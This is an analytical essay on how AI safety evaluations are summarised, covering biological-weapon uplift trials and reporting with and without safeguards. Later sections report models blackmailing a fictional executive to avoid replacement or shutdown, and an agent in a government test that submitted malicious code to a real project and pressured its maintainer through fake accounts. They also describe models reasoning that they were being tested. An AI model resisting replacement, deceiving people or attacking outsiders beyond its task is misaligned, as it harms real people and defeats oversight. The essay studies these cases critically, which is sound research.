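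The published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, which is consistent with the models helping somewhat. RAND's reassurance still has some support, because no plan was rated satisfactory, and adding 0.8 points to the average internet-only score of 3.5 gives 4.3, which still means multiple flaws on RAND's scale. The study is better evidence that these models couldn't turn a bad plan into a good one than that they made no difference.

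OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the same month. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students each completed five research tasks, and half of each group could use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10. Average scores were higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

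That last finding depends on a statistical choice. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students. If it counted all 50 comparisons, each needed a p-value below 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

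Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done that. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, and that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that using the model makes people more accurate. His argument is stronger, though a single test is more convincing when researchers commit to it before seeing the data.

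Marcus then made a weaker claim of his own, suggesting that experts were "four times more likely to succeed" with GPT-4. On one task, four of the 25 experts with the model scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, the group using it would still get at least four of those five high scores about 17% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Marcus had also picked this comparison from several, and the Bonferroni correction is meant for that situation.

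Within days, some headlines played down the increase in both groups' scores more than OpenAI had, reporting it as no effect. The subtitle of *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the model "no more risky than online search", although the article itself described GPT-4 as barely more helpful than the web. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, and its writer later added a note about Marcus's objection. By contrast, Anders (2024) kept the small effect in its title, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*.

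### What "not significant" leaves open

"No significant uplift" means that the data don't rule out an effect of zero. A study can support a claim of "no uplift" only if it rules out every effect large enough to matter.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

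Hong and colleagues give the ratio of these rates as 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +7 by a method based on Wilson's intervals. This interval includes zero, so the trial found no significant uplift. But it also includes an increase of seven points, which would mean that models had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to more than 13%. The data are therefore consistent with both the headline "AI does not help novices in the lab" and the headline "AI may double novices' success".

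So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to show whether models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" would have been the most likely result even if models had doubled the odds.

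The other results mostly favoured people with access to the models, who had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance, but it still matters to someone worried about missing a danger. They wrote that models "did not substantially increase" completion but brought "a modest performance benefit", which is a fair summary as long as "substantially" means by more than about 2.6 times.

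### Extra protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had presented a less ambiguous result more cautiously. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on its tests of the model published at release, described a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%. Anthropic reported the ratio as 2.53.

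Anthropic's own analysis had treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as an acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it so close to the limit that the company was "unable to rule out" the need for AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic also took into account that outside specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages, and that it scored 83% on one automated test, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign that the protections were necessary.

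The caution also made sense statistically. Anthropic put a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. If those margins are 95% intervals, the ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4, and if they are standard errors, the range is wider. Either way, the data don't show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8.

No result could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with the model would have produced a ratio of only 4. The blog post *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* makes this point and quotes a reply conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". A reader who learned only that Opus 4 was far below the level of significant risk would not have known that the level was unreachable.

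Anthropic's emphasis changed over the summer. In the system card, it noted that all participants had made critical errors, which suggests that none of the plans would have worked. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which Anthropic published that September, reported that people using Claude had made "substantially fewer critical failures" than the others. Both statements are true of the same trial, and the other three studies allow a similar choice of emphasis.

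| Study | Reassuring summary | Worrying summary |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Teams with a model scored slightly lower | The models could have added up to 0.8 points |
| OpenAI, 2024 | No difference was significant after correction | A single test of total accuracy would have been significant |
| Opus 4, 2025 | The ratio was under Anthropic's limit | Scores more than doubled |
| Laboratory trial, 2026 | 5.2% succeeded with models and 6.6% without | People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps |

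### The burden of proof

The headline from an inconclusive study depends largely on what people assume by default. It becomes "no evidence of uplift" if they assume a model is safe until a test proves it dangerous, and "we cannot rule out uplift" if they assume it is dangerous until a test proves it safe. RAND's publicity followed the first assumption and Anthropic's announcement the second. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, quotes Anthropic calling its decision a "precautionary and provisional action". According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

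The two possible mistakes harm different people. If a developer adds protections to a harmless model, it pays for them and may lose customers, and biologists with legitimate questions get refusals. If it releases a dangerous model without protections, the harm falls mainly on the public, including people who have never used the product.

Suppose that missing a real danger would do 100 times as much harm as protecting people from an imaginary one. Protections are then worth adding whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The figure of 100 is a value judgment that can't be derived from an uplift study or from a significance threshold of 0.05.

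OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that for risks like these, false negatives (missed dangers) might do much more harm than false alarms. Yet the Bonferroni correction makes false negatives more likely. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting to see whether a biological threat occurs before deciding on safeguards. OpenAI later classified ChatGPT Agent as having high biological capability because, as NTI's *Risky Business* explains, it believed the system might meaningfully help novices.

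The burden of proof also affects what kind of study a developer would want to run. If a model counts as safe until someone finds significant uplift, a small study suits the developer, because small studies rarely find significant effects. A developer that has to rule out uplift needs a larger study, because a small one's confidence interval will be too wide to exclude much. This is a good reason for governments to put the burden on developers, separate from the consequences of each kind of mistake.

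The precautionary approach has a problem too, because no study can rule out every possible effect. "We cannot rule it out" would be true of almost any model after a trial with ten people, and policymakers will learn little if they hear it about every release. The statement becomes informative when the evaluator specifies in advance how large an effect would be worrying. The laboratory trial makes a tripling of success on a typical task look unlikely but doesn't exclude a doubling, so it offers some reassurance to an official whose threshold for concern is a fivefold increase, but not to one whose threshold is a twofold increase.

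Sometimes the most useful summary of a study is that it was inconclusive. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and observed no uplift, but the tasks were basic and even the people without a model did well. In September 2025, it wrote that the pilot had not provided strong evidence "one way or another". That wording is less striking than a report of no uplift, but decision makers are less likely to mistake it for reassurance.

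A legislator could cite RAND for either view on whether AI models increase the risk of biological weapons. Almost two years after RAND's first study, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warned in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed safety assessments may create "a false sense of security". The two studies' conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because the models had improved a great deal in between and Brent and McKelvey used case studies instead of a randomised comparison.

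### With safeguards or without them

These studies also tested different versions of models. The RAND teams used models with safeguards, and one of the two models refused so many questions that its users often went back to ordinary searches. Mouton and colleagues therefore learned more about how those products would help an attacker in 2023 than about what information the models contained. During the experiment, they added a team with experience of bypassing safeguards, and that team wrote the highest-scoring plan. However, they attribute the plan's success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, and fewer experts scored it than scored the other plans.

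OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while its students used the standard version. The difference between the experts' gain of 0.88 points and the students' gain of 0.25 could therefore reflect the experts' training, the lack of refusals or both. The study can't support the natural headline "GPT-4 helps experts more than students."

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards, because either result alone misleads. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous if someone gets around the refusals. If a model answers such requests, it may do little harm because it knows too little, but its developer has learned that the safeguards won't hold for a more capable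 successor.

Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, reviewed what developers had published by early 2025.

| Developer and models | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed | Detailed |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed thresholds, using a "low-refusal" version | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | More refusals than before, but no rates |
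| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on uplift, version unclear | One sentence on uplift, version unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen | None | A brief check |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. Without the model version, the size of the test or a definition of "meaningful", a reader can't tell whether the test was thorough enough to detect an uplift if there was one.

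Bowen and colleagues also ran their own comparison of four models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions that rarely trigger refusals. They then asked the models 39 dangerous questions and measured how often each one complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on the chemistry questions, at 55% and 45%. Either test alone would have hidden some of these differences.

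The verdict on each model depended on the limit Bowen and colleagues chose. If a score of 60% on the knowledge test is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before release. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four models might be fit for release. The paper gives both readings. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their summary for a wider audience, applies only the 60% limit and opens with a warning that GPT-4o presented "serious safety concerns". Only further down does it call the limit arbitrary and purely illustrative.

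One practical objection to reporting both tests is that a developer needs only one good argument that a model is safe. It is enough to show either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues answer that policymakers also need to plan for failed safeguards and for later models. This is convincing for capable models, but for a weak one the second test may not be worth running.

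Another objection is that the version without safeguards may not exist. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so they would have to build a separate version for the test, and somebody could steal it. Bowen and colleagues recommend strict access controls for such versions. Where publishing exact scores would be dangerous, they suggest announcing only whether a model crossed a threshold and giving the details to a government institute. An announcement that a model was below the threshold would conceal how close it came, which was the most important part of the result for Opus 4.

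### What companies report now

Few developers were running uplift studies with people by mid-2025. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a study for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. The entry for OpenAI is "None" despite its GPT-4 study, presumably because that study tested a much older model.

Independent assessors have begun to ask for both versions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, requests one version as close as possible to the product and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which version it used for each test and says in its public report if its access was inadequate. It also publishes its reports alongside the developers' so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

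Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes one model sold under two names. Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A journalist could accurately lead with either conclusion.

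A model's name can also mislead readers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that, according to the company's capability assessments, Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. Those assessments presumably tested the underlying model without safeguards, but Fable 5 is the name of the version with them. Someone who knows Fable 5 only as a product could conclude that any subscriber can get this help.

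## Blackmail and dishonesty: describing what a model did

When people remember a safety test for something the model did, whoever reports it has to choose a verb. Most of the verbs that fit, such as "blackmail", "lie" and "attack", normally describe people. They can make a test sound like a crime report, but a plainer description can make a serious result sound like a software fault. Anthropic faced this choice in 2025, after tests in which a model threatened fictional people, and again in 2026, after a British government test in which the people were real.

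### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic first described the blackmail test in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which also reported the trial on planning biological weapons. The model played an assistant at a fictional company. It could learn from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values.

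Anthropic added that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When Opus 4 had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

A month later, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). In the main blackmail test, the model's instructions gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness, and an executive with a different goal planned to shut it down that afternoon. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted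 for them, the rates were 9% and 1%.

In another variation, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. Tests may therefore understate how often models would use blackmail outside them, although a model's statement about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

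Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that their setup was artificial. They had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and had put the important facts unusually close together. They also reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

### What the headlines left out

The BBC's May 2025 headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, gives only one condition for the blackmail. The test had at least three others: the compromising emails, the instruction about long-term goals, and the lack of any other way for the model to avoid replacement, which "resorts to" only hints at. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably think that telling a chatbot it would be removed was enough to cause blackmail.

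TechCrunch's *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline* also left out that the engineers were fictional. "When engineers try" makes it sound as if this kept happening at Anthropic's offices. VentureBeat's headline about the June study referred to "up to 96% blackmail rate against executives". "Up to" is accurate, but 96% was the highest rate among 16 models, and the executives were fictional.

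A percentage makes the problem worse, because readers expect a rate to describe some population of cases. The 96% is a rate across repeated runs of one story, which researchers wrote to see whether they could produce the behaviour. Measuring how often an AI assistant would blackmail somebody at work would require a sample of real workplace situations, and hardly any of those would include both a planned shutdown and evidence of an affair. Like the US Government Accountability Office's covert tests, these runs showed that something can happen, but not how often.

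Leaving out the fact that the model's options were restricted probably misled people most. Deployers who read only that models turn to blackmail learn to fear them, but don't learn that they should consider giving an AI agent a way to raise an objection, which is an obvious precaution.

The result still matters when the missing details are included, because models from five developers made threats in at least 79% of runs without being told to. An accurate headline could have been "AI models blackmailed a fictional executive when a test left them few alternatives", which is only slightly longer than TechCrunch's.

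### A real software project

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it might use. The model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer did not accept it.

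AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. On 23 October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. AISI (2026) wrote that models "took unsanctioned actions against real people" and that Mythos 5 "attempted" a supply-chain attack. Readers can tell from "attempted" that the attack failed. "Unsanctioned" means only that the models lacked permission, so a reader can accept it without deciding what, if anything, the model believed.

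Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also uses "unsanctioned" and defines it as going beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. But Anthropic went further than AISI by writing that the actions "impacted real people and organizations" and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), by calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". It is a little surprising that the developer used the harsher moral term about its own model. Anthropic trains Claude to be honest, so it may have chosen the word to show that the model fell short of Anthropic's own standard.

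AISI's October statement that "no real-world harm was caused" is compatible with "impacted", because pressure from several invented people affects a maintainer even if the software is unharmed. But a legislator who read only one of these descriptions would get a different sense of how serious the incident was than one who read only the other.

### Who hacked whom

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) used the blunter verb "hacking" for the August disclosure. Its first sentence, about models that tried, "and sometimes succeeded", to compromise other people's systems, covered two disclosures at once. A reader who stopped at that sentence would not know which attempts had worked. OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during tests by a firm called Irregular, while the attempts AISI reported were unsuccessful. The article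 was more careful further down, where it reported that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the researchers did not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Other outlets were less precise. The Record, which covers cybersecurity, reported that the agent had "planted malicious code in a real software project". Most people would take "planted" to mean that the code got in. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) uses "push", which conveys the pressure without implying success. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) suggests that harm occurred and that the model disregarded it, but AISI had found no harm. ABC News did not mention a test in its headline, *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026), or in the summary beneath it, where it wrote that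 the models "acted on their own", so readers could easily picture software loose on the internet with no one in charge.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) made AISI the subject of the sentence instead of the model, writing that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. "Companies" describes the targets loosely, but he makes a fair point with his choice of subject. If the subject is Mythos 5, a policymaker will naturally ask what is wrong with the model, while if it is AISI, they will ask why a government body gave such a model access to the internet.

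Both questions are reasonable. In August, AISI accepted part of the responsibility, writing that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Axios adds that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. That slightly weakens the case for calling the behaviour "unsanctioned", though a tester shouldn't have to specify every stranger an agent may not deceive.

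The two October publications put the test conditions in different places. Anthropic explained in its opening paragraph that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, that this was no longer AISI's standard practice, and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to generally released models were off. AISI opened with what the models had done. It had already described the conditions as "deliberately permissive" in its August *Incident Report*. The organisations' interest in emphasising each other's mistakes explains this difference only partly, if at all, because AISI had admitted that its own design contributed and Anthropic had accused its own model of dishonesty.

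### Counting the incident

The August and October publications also contain several different counts, all of them accurate.

| Count | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 122 runs (8%) | Runs of any tested model with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | AISI, August |
| 19 actions | Separate actions, often several in one run | AISI and Axios, August |
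| 9 of 43 runs (21%) | Runs of Mythos 5 with such action | Anthropic, October |
| 60% of 500 runs | Simulated runs in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code | AISI's technical report, October |

Anthropic's denominator makes its model look worse than AISI's does, because AISI's 8% includes models that behaved better. If Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs, the other models together account for one in 79 runs. For a deployer considering Mythos 5, 21% is the relevant figure, although with only 43 runs, the Wilson interval is about 11% to 35%. That figure also comes from runs in which the agent had its cyber safeguards switched off and a difficult hacking task to complete.

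The count of 19 actions is easy to misuse. Willison quotes AISI's technical report as finding "19 instances" across 122 runs. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, about twice the share of runs affected, because some runs contained more than one action. Axios reported the 19 actions without the number of runs, but included AISI's explanation that they came from "a few connected behaviors".

The 60% comes from a later experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested whether the incident was a fluke by running eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting after earlier attempts had failed. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

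A report should use different verbs for those last two zeros. When the models stopped short of an attack, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned about practical obstacles. "Refrained" might suit Opus 5.5, but "did not manage to" is closer for GPT-5.5, and a deployer who read "0%" in both rows of a table would miss the difference. The improvement in newer Anthropic models is also ambiguous. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to reason that they might be in a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret too, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

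### The chimpanzee comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, many of them AISI researchers, makes the main argument against describing models in mental terms. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had interpreted striking episodes generously. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some took this as an invented compound word, but she might have named the water and then the bird. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that much of his signing imitated or responded to his teachers.

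Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in some research on scheming, which relied too much on anecdotes, used too little theory and too readily attributed human traits to models. Saying that a model "schemes" or "deceives" implies that it has beliefs and intentions, but the behaviour in a transcript usually has other possible explanations. The model might be following a hint in its instructions, or continuing the kind of story in which a cornered employee discovers an affair. They recommended stating hypotheses in advance, using proper control conditions and avoiding mental-state language that the evidence doesn't support.

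In the blackmail tests, "Opus 4 wrote a message threatening to reveal an affair" describes what happened, while "Opus 4 wanted to survive" offers an explanation that the 84% figure doesn't establish. The word "blackmail" falls somewhere between the two. It means threatening to disclose something unless the victim complies, and the messages did contain such a threat. Replacing it with "generated coercive text" would only make the description more detached.

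Defenders of mental-state words can appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well. For example, thinking that a chess program "wants to protect its queen" helps an opponent anticipate its moves in a way that a description of its arithmetic doesn't. On this view, "deceive" is appropriate if it leads readers to predict the model's other behaviour correctly.

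### Testing "motivated reasoning"

Järviniemi and colleagues tested a mental-state term in this way. During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas" and stated that they were simulated. A neutral summary would be that the model made a mistake. The researchers suspected "motivated reasoning" (their quotation marks), meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue.

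The two descriptions predict different things. If the model was merely mistaken, its errors should sometimes have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real, and good evidence should have stopped the attack. The researchers asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers. One common argument was that a real person would not publicly mention using AI coding tools, though many programmers do. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more bad arguments than less capable models from the same developer, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them.

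To test the effect of evidence, they replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting with the notes the model had to work from. They first replaced misleading words in the notes, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

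Here the milder description would have been misleading. A deployer told that Mythos 5 "mistook real people for simulated ones" would naturally try to fix the problem by giving it accurate information, which had no effect in these replays. A deployer told that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning" would have expected this. The second description also suggests that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may fail to flag bad behaviour. Anthropic found this problem in a separate incident, where its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

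The term still implies more than the experiment showed. Järviniemi and colleagues think the "motivation" is probably to complete tasks, and suspect that training rewarded reasoning that made tasks easier to complete. But they had no access to training details and describe their evidence for the cause as relatively indirect. Much of that evidence is also what models wrote about themselves.

The claim that the models *knew* they were harming someone is stronger still. Six of the seven models in one comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour. The evidence for "knew" therefore depends partly on the wording of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry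 over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a model could give the right answer in conversation but not act on it as an agent.

Anthropic had been less cautious in the system card it published for Mythos 5 in June, before the incident. It wrote that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic based this on interpretability analyses, which examine a model's internal activity and presumably showed that something associated with transgression was active at the time. That is a useful finding, but a legislator would probably take "aware" to mean that the model had a guilty conscience. In August, AISI was more tentative about the incident itself, writing in the passage Willison quotes that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real. However, AISI's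 next sentence states that Mythos 5 "decided" to attempt the attack, which suggests that even careful writers find such words hard to avoid.

### Does human-like wording change readers' minds?

Critics of human-like language also argue that words such as "thinks" or "hallucinates" lead the public to overestimate AI systems, or to blame the system instead of the company that built it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects people's views.

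They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and asked about their views on AI before and after reading one of five packets of three articles. Two packets were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two were about the recommendation systems that suggest films or products. The two packets on each topic had the same content, but one described the systems in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. For example, one human-like article said nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", warned of severe dangers. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, they had 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the fifth packet.

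The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. By the usual convention, a value between one-third and three is inconclusive. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes. These included who people held responsible for harm, whether they expected humans to lose control of AI, and how much they trusted safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether people thought AI would match human teachers.

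The warnings made participants less positive about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (36.87). They had little or no effect on how much responsibility participants assigned to users (4.83 in favour of no change) or developers (3.27), or on their expectations about AI replacing human work (7.01).

A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, so 147,324 does not mean an enormous effect. With 97 readers and a common default assumption about plausible effect sizes, it corresponds to an average change of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. By the same rough calculation, 36.87 corresponds to a little under 0.4. Both effects are about as large as the typical framing effects in the disease problem, though they are changes within one group of people, while the framing studies compared two groups.

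The result on societal impact is the more trustworthy of the two, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time, in the same order for everyone, so people may have been responding partly to the new questions. They also tested the warnings only by measuring changes among the people who read them. A comparison with readers of the four other packets would have better shown how much of the change came from the warnings.

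Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. Human-like wording about language models did not make their descriptions more human-like (a Bayes factor of 17.964 in favour of no difference). Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the warnings did, but they give a figure of 2.671, close to the 2.893 they call weak for another result.

This evidence counts against the simple version of the critics' claim, that a few human-like verbs in an article will noticeably change what people think of AI. It fits the broader finding that what a message includes often matters more than how it is worded. It also suggests that the blackmail headlines misled readers more by omitting that the model's options were restricted than by using the verb "blackmail".

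The experiment is less reassuring about language models than the combined results suggest. For the two language-model packets alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on how much responsibility people assigned to the AI system itself and on whether humans would lose control, which are two of the critics' main concerns. Participants also read for less than an hour, and reading about models that "think" and "lie" every week for three years may have effects that one sitting can't reveal. Hou and colleagues point out that even small effects could matter across a large population.

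The wording they tested was also fairly mild. The four main packets were neutral explainers that used no phrases like "a severe form of dishonesty". The fifth packet, which included Anthropic's article about the blackmail tests, did contain such strong accusations. But the researchers did not edit the article's language or write a plain version for comparison, so nobody can separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the words.

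The experiment also doesn't address the main concern of Summerfield and colleagues, which was that researchers draw conclusions their evidence doesn't support. A mental-state word can be wrong even if it doesn't change public opinion. To find out how such words affect decision makers, somebody would have to give officials the same account of the Mythos 5 incident in two versions, one in which the model "lied to a maintainer" and one in which it "sent a maintainer false messages from accounts it had created". The officials would then decide whether to allow the model in their department.

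## Whether a neutral framing exists

An official reading about the Mythos 5 incident could reasonably ask for a neutral account that neither excuses nor accuses the model, and most evaluators would say they try to provide one. But "neutral" has several meanings, and a report can be neutral in one sense and slanted in another.

### Three meanings of neutral

A description is literally neutral if it adds nothing to the data. It is neutral in effect if readers reach the same judgment they would have reached by studying the full record. It is neutral in intent if the writer did not choose it to push readers towards a conclusion.

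The invented model described earlier answered 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, while its predecessor answered 10. A marketing team might write that the model "refused 98% of harmful requests". The sentence adds nothing to the data, but the team chose it to reassure buyers, who would find it less reassuring if they knew about the predecessor. A government institute whose template always gives the refusal rate would print the same sentence without meaning to reassure anyone, and it would mislead readers just as much. An engineer who writes "somewhat worse than the last version, though this could be chance" adds a judgment to the counts, but probably leaves readers better informed than the institute does.

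Literal neutrality is the easiest of these to check, but it does little for readers. *What do we know about communicating risk*, a brief medical review, describes how patients with high blood pressure responded to different accurate statements of the benefit of treatment. Few would have refused treatment after reading the relative reduction in risk, but 23% would have refused after reading the absolute reduction, 32% after reading the number needed to treat, and 56% after reading their own probability of benefiting. At most one of these rates can match that of fully informed patients, and the figures don't show which.

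An evaluator could roughly test whether a summary of an AI safety evaluation is neutral in effect by giving a panel the full test record and a few days to study it, then comparing the panel's judgments with those of people who read only the summary. Panel members would still disagree, because some would care more about safety and others about usefulness. If the summary were neutral, its readers' judgments would match the panel's in both their average and their spread.

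### The case that framing effects are errors

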